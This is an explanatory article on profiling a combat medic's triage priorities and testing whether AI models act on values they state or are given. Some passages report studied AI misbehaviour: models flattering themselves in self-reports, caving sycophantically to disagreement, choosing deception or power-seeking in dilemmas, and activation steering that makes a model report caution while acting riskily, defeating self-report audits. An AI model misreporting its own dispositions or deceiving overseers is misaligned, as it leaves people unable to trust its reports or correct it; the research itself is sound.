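- Half of each, added together, gives about 0.073 bits.

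An agent with the medic's priorities reversed, 20/80, would differ from her by about 0.278 bits. The measure therefore rises slowly at first, so a value that looks close to zero can represent a considerable difference in behaviour.

Even when the divergence is zero, the agent could choose differently from the medic about a particular casualty, because the divergence compares only their overall shares.

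### Why one number was not enough

Cohn and colleagues first considered giving each agent a single number to match. They compared this with the distributions in a small internal test, which used three other attributes and scenarios set in places such as deserts, jungles and submarines. With single-number targets, most scores for how well an agent matched its target fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of a possible 1, even when the researchers had written the agent's decisions to match perfectly. Distributions spread the scores over a wider range, so the researchers used them from then on.

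They do not explain why the scores bunched together, but a simple example shows how it could happen. A medic who switches priority when supplies run low might score 0 on half the probes and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. An agent that copied all her decisions would miss that average by half the scale on every probe, while an agent that always chose a compromise would appear to match her perfectly.

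A wider range of scores lets researchers tell good matches from bad ones, but it doesn't show that the profiles are accurate, since random scores would also be widely spread.

Estimating a distribution also takes more data than estimating an average. Cohn and colleagues do not show how they reached their estimate of 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, but sampling error alone makes it plausible. If the medic favours saving the most people 80% of the time, the share of such answers in a sample of n has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ n), and about 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of 80%.

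| Probes answered | Approximate margin around 80% |
|---|---|
| 6 | ±33 percentage points |
| 12 | ±23 |
| 30 | ±15 |
| 50 | ±11 |

Six answers can barely distinguish this medic from someone who picks each option half the time. Even so, Cohn and colleagues used about 12 probes per attribute in their first trial, a number they later judged too few, and six in the next. Kernel density estimation smooths a small sample without adding data. Two sets of six answers from the same medic would often produce different curves, so some of the measured distance between her and an agent would be due to chance.

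### Calibration on a larger group

Cohn and colleagues addressed this by learning more from each probe. In their earlier method, experts decided how much each choice counted towards an attribute. In the calibration method, a larger group of people first answers both simple trade-off questions and the more realistic probes. The researchers use the group's answers to estimate how likely someone with a given priority is to make each choice on each probe. They can then infer a new medic's profile by comparing her answers with these estimates.

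An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose half of all medics give saving the most lives a high priority and half give it a low one. On one probe, 90% of the first group and 60% of the second choose casualty B. On a harder probe, the figures are 50% and 10%. If our medic chooses B on the first probe, the chance that she belongs to the high-priority group rises from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If she chooses B on the second, it rises to 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6). Choosing B on both raises it to 88%. Choosing B on the second probe is much stronger evidence of a high priority, and a method that counted both answers equally would not reflect that.

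Most of the burden then falls on the calibration group, whose members have to answer the long set of questions only once. The drawback is that the method uses other people's answers to interpret each medic's. If most people who choose B do so to save lives, the method will attribute the same motive to a medic who chose B because he was nearer. The calibration group also has to resemble the medic being measured, because civilians could struggle with a probe that any combat medic would settle by protocol.

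Cohn and colleagues developed the method after quality of life had performed poorly in their last trial, then used it to recalculate that trial's results. The new profiles predicted people's trust in an agent better. That is encouraging, but a scoring method developed in response to disappointing results may suit only those results. A fair test would apply the finished method to new participants.

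### From immersive to salient scenarios

In the first trial, participants read some scenarios as text and experienced others in virtual reality. The researchers found that participants often didn't understand the scenarios clearly enough to apply their priorities with confidence. A medic who wants to save the most lives can't show it if she can't tell which casualty is more likely to survive. The researchers therefore stopped trying to make the scenarios immersive and tried to make the trade-offs easy to see. They cut each scenario to six probes and added TRISS scores, estimates of injury severity that they derived from vital signs participants could already see.

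The scores could create the priority they are supposed to help measure, because showing a number beside each casualty encourages people to compare numbers. A medic who usually goes to whoever is screaming might start choosing by survival odds because the screen makes them prominent. Her profile would then describe how she decides when someone else has assessed the casualties for her. The effect would be stronger for saving the most lives than for quality of life, since an injury score is a better guide to survival than to whether someone will walk again. This could be one reason why saving the most lives initially gave better results.

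Cohn and colleagues write that the injury scores improved clarity without constraining people's judgement. But the last trial also changed the length of the scenarios, the way the researchers built distributions and what participants saw of the agent's decisions, so we can't tell which effects came from the scores. Researchers could test this directly by showing the scores to a random half of the participants. If the scores only reduce confusion, medics who see them should answer more consistently without moving towards either priority on average. If the scores create a priority, answers should shift towards saving the most lives, especially among people who had shown little interest in it.

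Whether the objection matters depends on how the agent will be used. If it will show the medic survival estimates in the field, a probe that includes them is realistic. If it will act alone when she is out of reach, its designers have to decide whether to copy the decisions she makes with good information or those she makes without it. Copying her informed decisions seems better, because few medics would want an agent to reproduce their guesses about who was bleeding most.

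### Predicting behaviour in virtual reality

A profile is only useful if it predicts choices outside the questions that produced it. McVay and colleagues tested whether scores from the probes predicted behaviour in an open-world virtual-reality simulation. This was less constrained than a list of options and closer to real triage. Their slides report that it did, for five kinds of behaviour:

- the order in which people treated casualties
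- decisions about evacuation
- tagging, which marks how urgently each casualty needs care
- proximity
- responses to a threat that the researchers introduced

This is the most relevant evidence so far for asking about priorities in the situation itself, because the people in the simulation did more than choose between the same answers again. But the slides give no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether an agent could use a medic's score to predict whom she will treat first. They also don't include which attributes predicted which behaviours or how many combinations the researchers tried. Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour make 20 possible comparisons, and on average one would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

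The simulation also did not test whether probes predict medics' behaviour better than a general questionnaire given to the same medics. This is the main comparison researchers would need to show that probes are worth the effort. Cohn and colleagues did give participants questionnaires on traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules, but they do not report how well these predicted participants' choices. No real lives were at stake in the simulation either, and people do not always do in reality what they do in a described or simulated dilemma.

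### Whether people give the same answer twice

Even a well-written probe is of limited use if the medic would answer it differently the next day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

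In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, almost everyone answered the three easy questions consistently. On the three controversial ones, between 12% and 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. In one controversial question, people chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependant and a longer wait, and a patient who would gain 20 years and work longer hours. Only five people gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

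These percentages understate how often two answers disagree. A person who makes her usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If researchers asked her only once, they would record her less usual answer about one time in seven and could not tell when they had.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (in one case, an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1). The best predictor of a change was how close the decision was for that person. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to features such as years of life gained, then used the weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. Among the controversial questions, participants' answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients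 were further apart (r = .43).

This is a problem for any method based on hard choices. Researchers learn nothing about the medic from a probe on which nearly everyone would choose B, so they look for choices that could go either way. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers near a person's dividing line are the most informative for a model of that person's decisions. But the medic is also most likely to change her mind on these close choices.

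The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and checked how often the models made the same prediction. Models from different sessions with the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed about 73% of the time. The true gap is probably wider than seven points. Much of the disagreement between sessions comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since even models trained on artificial answers that followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time. The models compared across people had less of this error because each used all of a person's sessions.

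In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the research with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, 6% to 20% of answers departed from a person's usual choice, depending on the question. Answers changed more often when each patient had some advantage. Models of the same person also tended to agree less as the time between sessions grew, but the relation was weak (a rank correlation of −.12).

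The 147 participants whose answers and models were both relatively stable came to rely on fewer features over time. Another 153 were unstable on both measures, and the importance they gave to each feature kept shifting. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. An agent may therefore serve some medics well and others badly, even if they all answer the same number of probes.

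Keswani and colleagues ask which preferences an agent should follow when a person's preferences change. Someone who stops considering a patient's alcohol use may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may be tired and taking a shortcut. The agent should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but a record of the person's choices looks the same in both.

This affects how to read Cohn and colleagues' distributions. A wide curve could come from a medic who adapts her choices to the circumstances by a consistent rule, as the idea of invariance suggests, or from one who can't make up her mind. An agent should try to learn the first medic's rule, but if it copied the second medic's wavering, it would be deciding who lives partly at random. Repeating some probes on another day would help tell the two apart, since the first medic should give the same answers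 in the same circumstances. Cohn and colleagues leave changes in profiles over time to future research.

The kidney studies used members of the public who had no time pressure and no stake in the result. Medics might choose more consistently because they have made similar choices before, or less consistently because they are exhausted. *ALIGN* and the In the Moment trials do not settle this, so anyone building a profile for a particular medic would have to measure how consistent that medic's choices are.

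### Choosing better questions

Researchers can reduce the number of questions by choosing each one in light of the last answer. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, do this for one priority, how someone weighs total harm against harm to the worst off. They represent it by a number p in the formula

harm score = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … )^(1/p)

where s is the harm to each group and w is the group's weight, which the researchers fix in advance. The person prefers the option with the lower score. At p = 1, only total weighted harm counts. As p grows, the worst-off group counts for more, until at infinity nothing else matters.

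Suppose one plan inflicts 8 units of harm on one group and none on another, while a second plan inflicts 5 on each, and both groups have a weight of one half. Someone with p = 1 scores the plans 4 and 5 and chooses the first, while someone who cares only about the worst off scores them 8 and 5 and chooses the second. The choice switches at p ≈ 1.47, so one answer is enough to tell whether a person's p is above or below that value. The next question divides the remaining range again. Ten questions can distinguish up to 1,024 ranges, and in Becquey and colleagues' experiments the method needed ten or fewer on average and never more than 25.

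That looks like much less work than 30 to 50 probes, but the two methods measure different things. Becquey and colleagues estimate one number and assume that it explains every answer. They don't measure how much a person varies, and their formula accounts for merit or a medic's own safety only if the researchers build it into the weights. The search also depends on each answer being typical of the person. If each of ten answers had a 14% chance of being uncharacteristic, all ten would be typical only about 22% of the time. An uncharacteristic answer to the first question could send the search to the wrong half of the scale, while one near the end would do little harm because the remaining range is small.

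Becquey and colleagues tested the method on four language models, all since surpassed, and not on people. The result depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models appeared to favour the lowest total harm when the search started at p = 1, and gave more priority to the worst off when it started at infinity. The researchers suggest that the models may have stuck to the position implied by the early questions, and propose asking some random questions to prevent this. People might be influenced in the same way, so a study with medics should start the search from both ends and check that the results agree.

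Researchers can also ask people why they chose as they did. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making? (2025)* is a qualitative study of how members of the public think hospitals should allocate kidneys, and it questions how well AI can simulate such judgements. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot explain why someone's preferences change, and they call for data on people's reasoning.

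Liscio compared ways of estimating a person's priorities from their choices and written reasons. When the two imply different values, the approach gives priority to the reasons. Suppose the medic treats A and writes that she wanted as many people as possible to survive. An agent that saw only her choice would conclude that she favours the worst off. Her reason suggests that she misread the odds and would otherwise have chosen B.

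This rule makes sense in a public consultation, where people have time to think and contribute mainly through written comments. It is riskier in triage. Strack and Gennerich found that the situation strongly affected how people justified an act they had been told to imagine, so a good reason may come after the choice instead of causing it. A medic who treated A because he was her friend may sincerely write that he was in the most danger. Giving priority to her reasons would then hide the effect of affiliation on her choice, which an agent's designers would need to know about.

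When a person's choice conflicts with their reason, it is probably more useful to ask another question. Liscio also describes a method that encourages people to reflect on their values by connecting what they write with the agent's estimate of their priorities. The agent could show the medic the same two casualties again, but with A as a stranger, and ask whether she would still treat him first.

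## Whether an AI model acts on the values it states or is given

Designers who have an accurate profile of the medic still need an agent that acts on it. Most such agents now run on a language model, which has tendencies of its own. Designers could profile the model to predict what it will do, for instance by asking how it weighs fairness against saving the most lives before it makes decisions about casualties. They could also give it the medic's profile to steer it towards her choices. A model that describes itself accurately might still ignore the medic's priorities, and one that follows instructions well might describe itself badly.

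### Asking a model about a specific act

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how well two questionnaires predict a model's behaviour, a standard Big Five inventory and one based on the theory of planned behaviour. That theory predicts an act from a person's intention to do it, their attitude towards it, what they think others expect and how much control they feel they have. Its questions name the act and the setting, such as whether the model intends to turn cards over carefully in a particular game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

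The researchers tested 11 models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large. All have since been surpassed. Each model did four tasks:

- risk-taking, in which it chose how many cards to turn over when a card could bring a gain or a loss
- sycophancy, in which it answered a moral dilemma, saw someone disagree and answered again
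- honesty, in which it rated its confidence in a factual answer and then rated it again on review
- implicit bias, a text version of a test for stereotyped associations

Each model was tested under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire wording. The correlations below show whether a model that reported a stronger intention or attitude under some combinations also behaved more in line with it under those combinations.

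| Task | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

Within one conversation, the average was .40 without the implicit-bias task and .25 with it. In that task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses. The researchers compare this to people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, and on the other three tasks the most predictive trait correlated only .06 or .07 with behaviour.

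The figure of .40 measures something different from the similar human figure, because it compares the same model under slightly different settings, whereas human studies compare different people. The questionnaire also came in two versions that described opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, the model can still read the questionnaire during the task, so a question about a policy may act as a mild instruction to adopt it.

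In the sycophancy tests, several models almost never gave way to the person who disagreed when the questionnaire was in the same conversation, but gave way 75–100% of the time when it was in a separate one. Their self-reports stayed fairly similar, which suggests that the questionnaire mainly affected their behaviour. Designers who asked a triage model whether it would stand by its assessment when a commander objected, and then tested it in the same chat, could be badly misled about what it would do in the field.

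Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour across separate conversations. The researchers then gave the models 30 character descriptions, hoping that a stable identity would restore the link in the others. Self-reports generally became more consistent, but behaviour did not, and no model that had lost the link regained it. A model told to be a cautious medic might describe itself as cautious every time without acting more cautiously.

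The researchers tested only short exchanges, not long tasks or tool use. Honesty is an encouraging exception, since most of the link between self-report and behaviour remained when the conversation changed. Designers may be able to learn something from a model's self-report about one behaviour even when its self-report about another is useless, but they would have to check each behaviour first.

### Whether a self-report is about the model

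An accurate self-report may also reflect general knowledge about AI. Someone who has never met our medic could predict that she will check whether a casualty is breathing, because nearly all medics do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this by asking models about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". Their nine sets of tests covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving up a correct answer when a user objects.

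They tested whether a model could predict in which situations it would show a behaviour more often. They used six small and medium-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The three larger models each ran with and without extra reasoning, for 12 entries in all.

When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves correlated .04 with what they did. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to .24, but their predictions about AI agents in general matched their behaviour just as well (.28). Other models' predictions about themselves correlated even more strongly with a given model's behaviour, at .35 on average. The large models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

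The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, although it sometimes did.

If all models behaved alike, a model would have nothing distinctive to report, and a low correlation would mean little. On a test of which academic subjects are hard, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Models differed much more in how they followed policies while using tools, but their self-reports did poorly there too. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before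 the training.

Designing questionnaires for language models rather than people does not seem to be enough to make models' self-reports match their behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one such questionnaire, with scales such as boldness, deference and verbosity. In a subset of nine models that included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, self-reports were unrelated or inversely related to human ratings on every scale except verbosity.

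### What models recommend in concrete situations

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched their measures of self-report and behaviour more closely. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into claims about the advice a model gives, such as recommending that people think about the future. From each claim they built situational judgement tests, which describe a realistic dilemma and offer one action that fits the claim and one that goes against it. The final set had 2,262 scenarios on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Ten people chose between the actions in each scenario.

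The researchers tested 25 models, from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 down to models small enough to run on a phone. They compared self-reports with recommendations only where fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a model wouldn't be giving the obvious answer. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

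That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the midpoint of a rating scale does not mean choosing an action half the time. If the scenarios made acting quickly look attractive, even a cautious adviser might often recommend it. Comparing models avoids this problem, since they all faced the same scenarios, and self-reports still often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less of the matching behaviour.

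When people were evenly divided over a scenario, a model's repeated answers still agreed more than 91% of the time on average, and answers pooled from ten models agreed at least 83% of the time. Most models might therefore favour the same casualty in a choice between A and B, even if medics were split. Changing to another model would probably not bring an agent meant to represent one medic closer to her view.

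In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to 47 Americans and ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Both groups then chose between actions in dilemmas based on Reddit posts, with each action representing one of Schwartz's ten values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was .41 for people and .32 for models. With only ten values in each comparison, that difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

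The average human value profile in the dilemmas was close to the models' profiles, but people varied much more than the models did. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98, while every pair of models had a correlation of at least .99. A model could therefore seem well matched to medics as a group and still be a poor match for our medic.

### Ranking a model's values from its choices

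If self-reports are unreliable, designers can infer a model's values from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called LitmusValues. It uses AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 situations that an AI system might face, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI that monitors research discovers that another AI has overstated how well a drug works. Reporting this would be truthful, but terminally ill children could lose access to the drug.

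Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled the values behind each action, using 16 categories drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Human raters checked 150 of the dilemmas and mostly agreed that the values supported the actions, with an average score of 4.25 out of 5.

Each choice counts as a contest that one side's values win. The researchers turn the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a highly rated opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. In the usual formula, a value rated Rₐ has an expected score against one rated Rᵦ of

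E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Rᵦ − Rₐ)/400)).

After each contest between two values, each value's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the value's expected score, and K sets how fast ratings move. Suppose K is 32 and truthfulness and protection both start at 1,000. If the model reports the false data, truthfulness rises to 1,016 and protection falls to 984. If protection had started at 1,200, truthfulness would have had an expected score of 0.24 and gained about 24 points. After thousands of contests, the ratings give a ranking of the model's values.

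The value rankings inferred from models' choices differed sharply from the rankings the models stated. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, for every pair of 16 values. Both models ranked privacy 14th, but it came first in the rankings inferred from their choices. The stated and inferred rankings correlated at −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude. The inferred rankings were also more consistent across settings than the stated rankings were across different wordings of the question.

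However, these "choices" are answers about described situations, so AIRiskDilemmas is closer to a set of hypothetical questions than to a record of behaviour. The labels are also ambiguous when several values support one action. In the drug example, concealing the false data serves both protection and collaboration with the other AI, so both values are counted as losing if the model tells the truth, even if only one influenced its choice.

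The rankings also depended on context, which a single overall ranking per model would not show. Across ten models, justice ranked about seven places higher when an action affected people than when it affected other AI systems, while truthfulness ranked about four places lower.

### Whether inferred values predict risky behaviour

Chiu and colleagues first looked for links between values and risky behaviour within the dilemmas. They calculated relative risk, which is the probability of a risky choice when a given value supports the action, divided by the probability when it doesn't. Truthfulness was associated with a 78% lower risk of power-seeking (relative risk 0.22). Care was associated with a 69% higher risk of deception (1.69), perhaps because protecting someone can involve lying to them or for them.

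Some of these links are nearly true by definition, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks, and labelling the same action both truthful and deceptive would be odd. Predicting results on a separate test is more convincing. The researchers used HarmBench, which measures whether models resist requests for help with harm such as cybercrime, biological weapons and misinformation. None of these requests appeared in the dilemmas.

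In a comparison of 28 models from families including GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek, models that ranked privacy, truthfulness or respect more highly tended to be safer on HarmBench, with rank correlations of .51, .43 and .40 respectively. Models that ranked care, learning or sustainability more highly tended to be less safe, with correlations of −.48, −.49 and −.55. The other ten values had no statistically significant correlation with safety.

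Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 30% of the variance in the models' ranks. Some of the 28 models came from the same family, so they are not 28 independent pieces of evidence. A developer that trains its models to refuse harmful requests may also train them to protect privacy, in which case the refusals would come from the training rather than from the value. The rankings could still help a hospital decide which of several models to examine more closely, but they would be of little use for predicting whether a particular model will deceive a commander to get a casualty treated.

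### How values change when a model uses tools

Besides answering questions, an agent looks up records, sends messages and changes things. It runs inside a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, though the tasks don't mention the conflict. Another language model judges the agent's whole sequence of actions against a scoring guide that psychologists checked.

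"Eliciting Context-Dependent Values for AI Agents in High-Risk Settings" tested 14 models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 397B. The researchers also gave four of the models the same items as multiple-choice questions. The same model ranked its values quite differently when it answered questions than when it acted.

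When Huang and colleagues measured Schwartz's values with a questionnaire, models put benevolence near the top and gave little weight to security. In the agent tasks, security was among the top three values for 10 of the 14 models, and benevolence was generally near the bottom. The two studies used different models, and work done through databases may offer more chances to protect data than to help a friend. But a designer who relied on the questionnaire would expect a caring agent that gives little weight to security, and might get one that puts security well ahead of benevolence.

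The harness also affected which values the models prioritized. Dong and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in a basic harness called ReAct and in Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Conformity ranked seventh for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ReAct but second in OpenClaw. OpenClaw reduced the preference for predictability in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but increased it in Kimi K2.5, so designers can't apply the same correction for a harness to every model.

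The researchers write that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. Harnesses clearly matter, but probably less than the researchers suggest. Scores on single values moved by more than one point in 74% of the comparisons between harnesses, while models' average scores differed by 0.33 to 1.25 points. But averages over many values naturally vary less than single values do. On the value of purity alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.40 and Grok 4.20 scored 3.27 in the same harness.

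Asking the agent about its habits would not replace this kind of testing. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared how 14 models typically behaved in everyday tasks with their answers to 23 multiple-choice questions about that behaviour, such as what they do when they can't meet all of a user's requirements. The two only partly matched. Designers of a triage agent would have to test the complete system that medics will use, and retest it whenever they changed the model or the harness.

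### Steering a model from the inside

A model's self-reports and behaviour might differ simply because a questionnaire and a task are different prompts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* using activation steering, which changes a model's internal processing instead of its instructions.

Each layer of a language model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for texts about taking risks, then subtract the average for texts about avoiding them. Adding the resulting direction to the activations while the model works pushes the model towards risk, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. The researchers could therefore apply the same push while the model filled in a questionnaire and, in a separate conversation, while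 it made a risky choice.

The experiments used four small open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. The models played the card game and another game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. They also completed a Big Five personality inventory and a questionnaire about risky activities. A push counted as having an effect only if it moved the result much further than pushes in random directions did.

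| Source of the direction | Cases in which it moved risky choices | Cases in which it moved self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Directions built from trait descriptions made models describe themselves as bolder without making them play more boldly. Directions built from a model's own choices changed how it played but had little effect on how it described itself. Pushing models harder along these directions did not remove the mismatch, so the use of two different prompts does not fully explain it.

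The directions from the model's choices did not capture a general appetite for risk either, since a direction taken from one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other. As in the research on people, part of the problem may be that such games measure risk-taking poorly. A push towards risk-taking that doesn't change a model's choices in a card game might still change its recommendations about surgery, but nobody has tested this.

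Task instructions seemed to affect both behaviour and self-reports, but mostly through their wording. One instruction, "flip as many cards as possible", could push the model towards larger numbers as well as towards risk. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these directions that reflected cues such as quantity, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. In triage, an instruction to save as many people as possible could similarly lead a model to favour whichever option contained the bigger number.

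The researchers also combined a direction that shifted behaviour with one that shifted self-reports. When both pointed the same way, self-reports and choices shifted together in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction made them shift opposite ways in 77% of cases. Someone with access to a model's internals could therefore make it report caution while it took more risks, and an audit based on self-reports would miss this. The experiments covered only small models making single decisions, so larger models acting over many steps may behave differently.

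### Giving a model values in words

Most designers will steer a model with written instructions, which need no access to its internals. Models can usually tell which action fits a value. In dilemmas from Huang and colleagues, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek models picked the action that matched a named value 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers told the models to answer as a person who strongly held the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell most, by 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for the value of achievement.

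The researchers interpret this drop as resistance to playing a role, but the two instructions ask for different things. A person who cares deeply about achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option, so a model that played such a person well would also score lower than one that simply matched actions to a label. The drop is small, which is good news for designers, at least when a single value is meant to determine the action.

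A medic's profile is a ranking, which is harder to follow. Dong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 an order for five moral values that was very different from the one each model normally showed. When the order was in an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the right place, compared with 1 for a random order. When the researchers put the order in a skill, a set of instructions built into the harness, the average rose to 3.7.

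The figure for skills uses the best of three harnesses for each model, which raises it somewhat. But the best of three random orders would get only about 1.8 values right, so luck does not explain the result. GPT-5.4 in Codex reproduced the whole order. These results make built-in instructions look promising for an agent that has to follow one medic's priorities, although the experiment covered only three models and one target order for each. The prompts and skills also ran in different harnesses, which may explain some of the improvement.

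What an agent sees can still pull it away from its instructions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) describes experiments with agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Telling the agents about the person's values or preferences changed their decisions, but they remained highly sensitive to whatever stood out on the page. General values led them to explore more, while concrete preferences made them more efficient and narrower in focus. A triage agent told to treat the worst off first might likewise depart from that rule if a screen displayed one casualty's survival odds in large red figures.

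### Learning a value from someone's choices

Designers could also show the model what the medic has chosen and let it infer her priorities. Triage agents set to match a person's attributes depend on a person or a model inferring those attributes correctly. Suppose that in every example she treats the casualty in greater danger, who is also the one nearer to her. An agent could learn that she puts the worst off first, or that she goes to whoever is closest.

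*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) created this kind of ambiguity on purpose. The researchers showed models 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always preferred options that combined one value with one surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a formally worded option that avoids harm over an informally worded one that promotes justice. The researchers then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose an informally worded option that avoids harm or a formally worded one that promotes justice.

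The nine models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, and Llama 3 in two sizes. On average, the models predicted the option that matched the user's value only 30% of the time, and every model did so less than half the time. Showing them more examples made almost no difference, and the larger version of a model usually did slightly worse than the smaller one. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

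All of these models are old, so the 30% figure may not apply to current ones. The other 70% of predictions also may not have been mistakes. The examples fitted both explanations equally well, and the researchers accept that predicting the value is not always the reasonable choice. Some of the surface features may also matter to people. In one test about contract-analysis software, the feature was whether the tool adapts to its users or always works the same way, which a lawyer could have good reasons to care about.

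People might do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test. When the researchers told participants which value the user preferred, participants predicted the matching option 91% of the time. This shows that people could recognise the values in the options, but it doesn't show whether they would have inferred them from the user's choices. Models also did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out the value for themselves.

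For our medic, the safest approach would be to state her priority in words and also choose examples that rule out the obvious alternatives, including some in which the casualty in greater danger is further away. Designers would then test the agent on new cases where the nearest casualty is not the one in most danger.

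## Shared values and trust in an AI agent

Even if testing shows that an agent follows our medic's priorities, she might still check every casualty herself and never let it decide anything. Designers who match an agent's values to a person's often hope that the person will also trust it. That idea draws on research into how people judge hazards such as pesticides and nuclear power.

### Salient value similarity

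A shopper can't test whether the pesticide residue on an apple is safe. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) proposes that people in her position trust those who seem to share their salient values, meaning the values they think relevant to the hazard. If she puts health above cheap food, she will trust a regulator who seems to do the same, even if they disagree about religion. Siegrist and colleagues call this social trust, which they define as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions about matters such as technology, medicine and public safety.

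Researchers surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted the researchers' model, in which similar values lead to trust, and trust makes a technology seem more beneficial and less risky. People who see large benefits in a technology usually see small risks, and this link weakened once the researchers accounted for trust.

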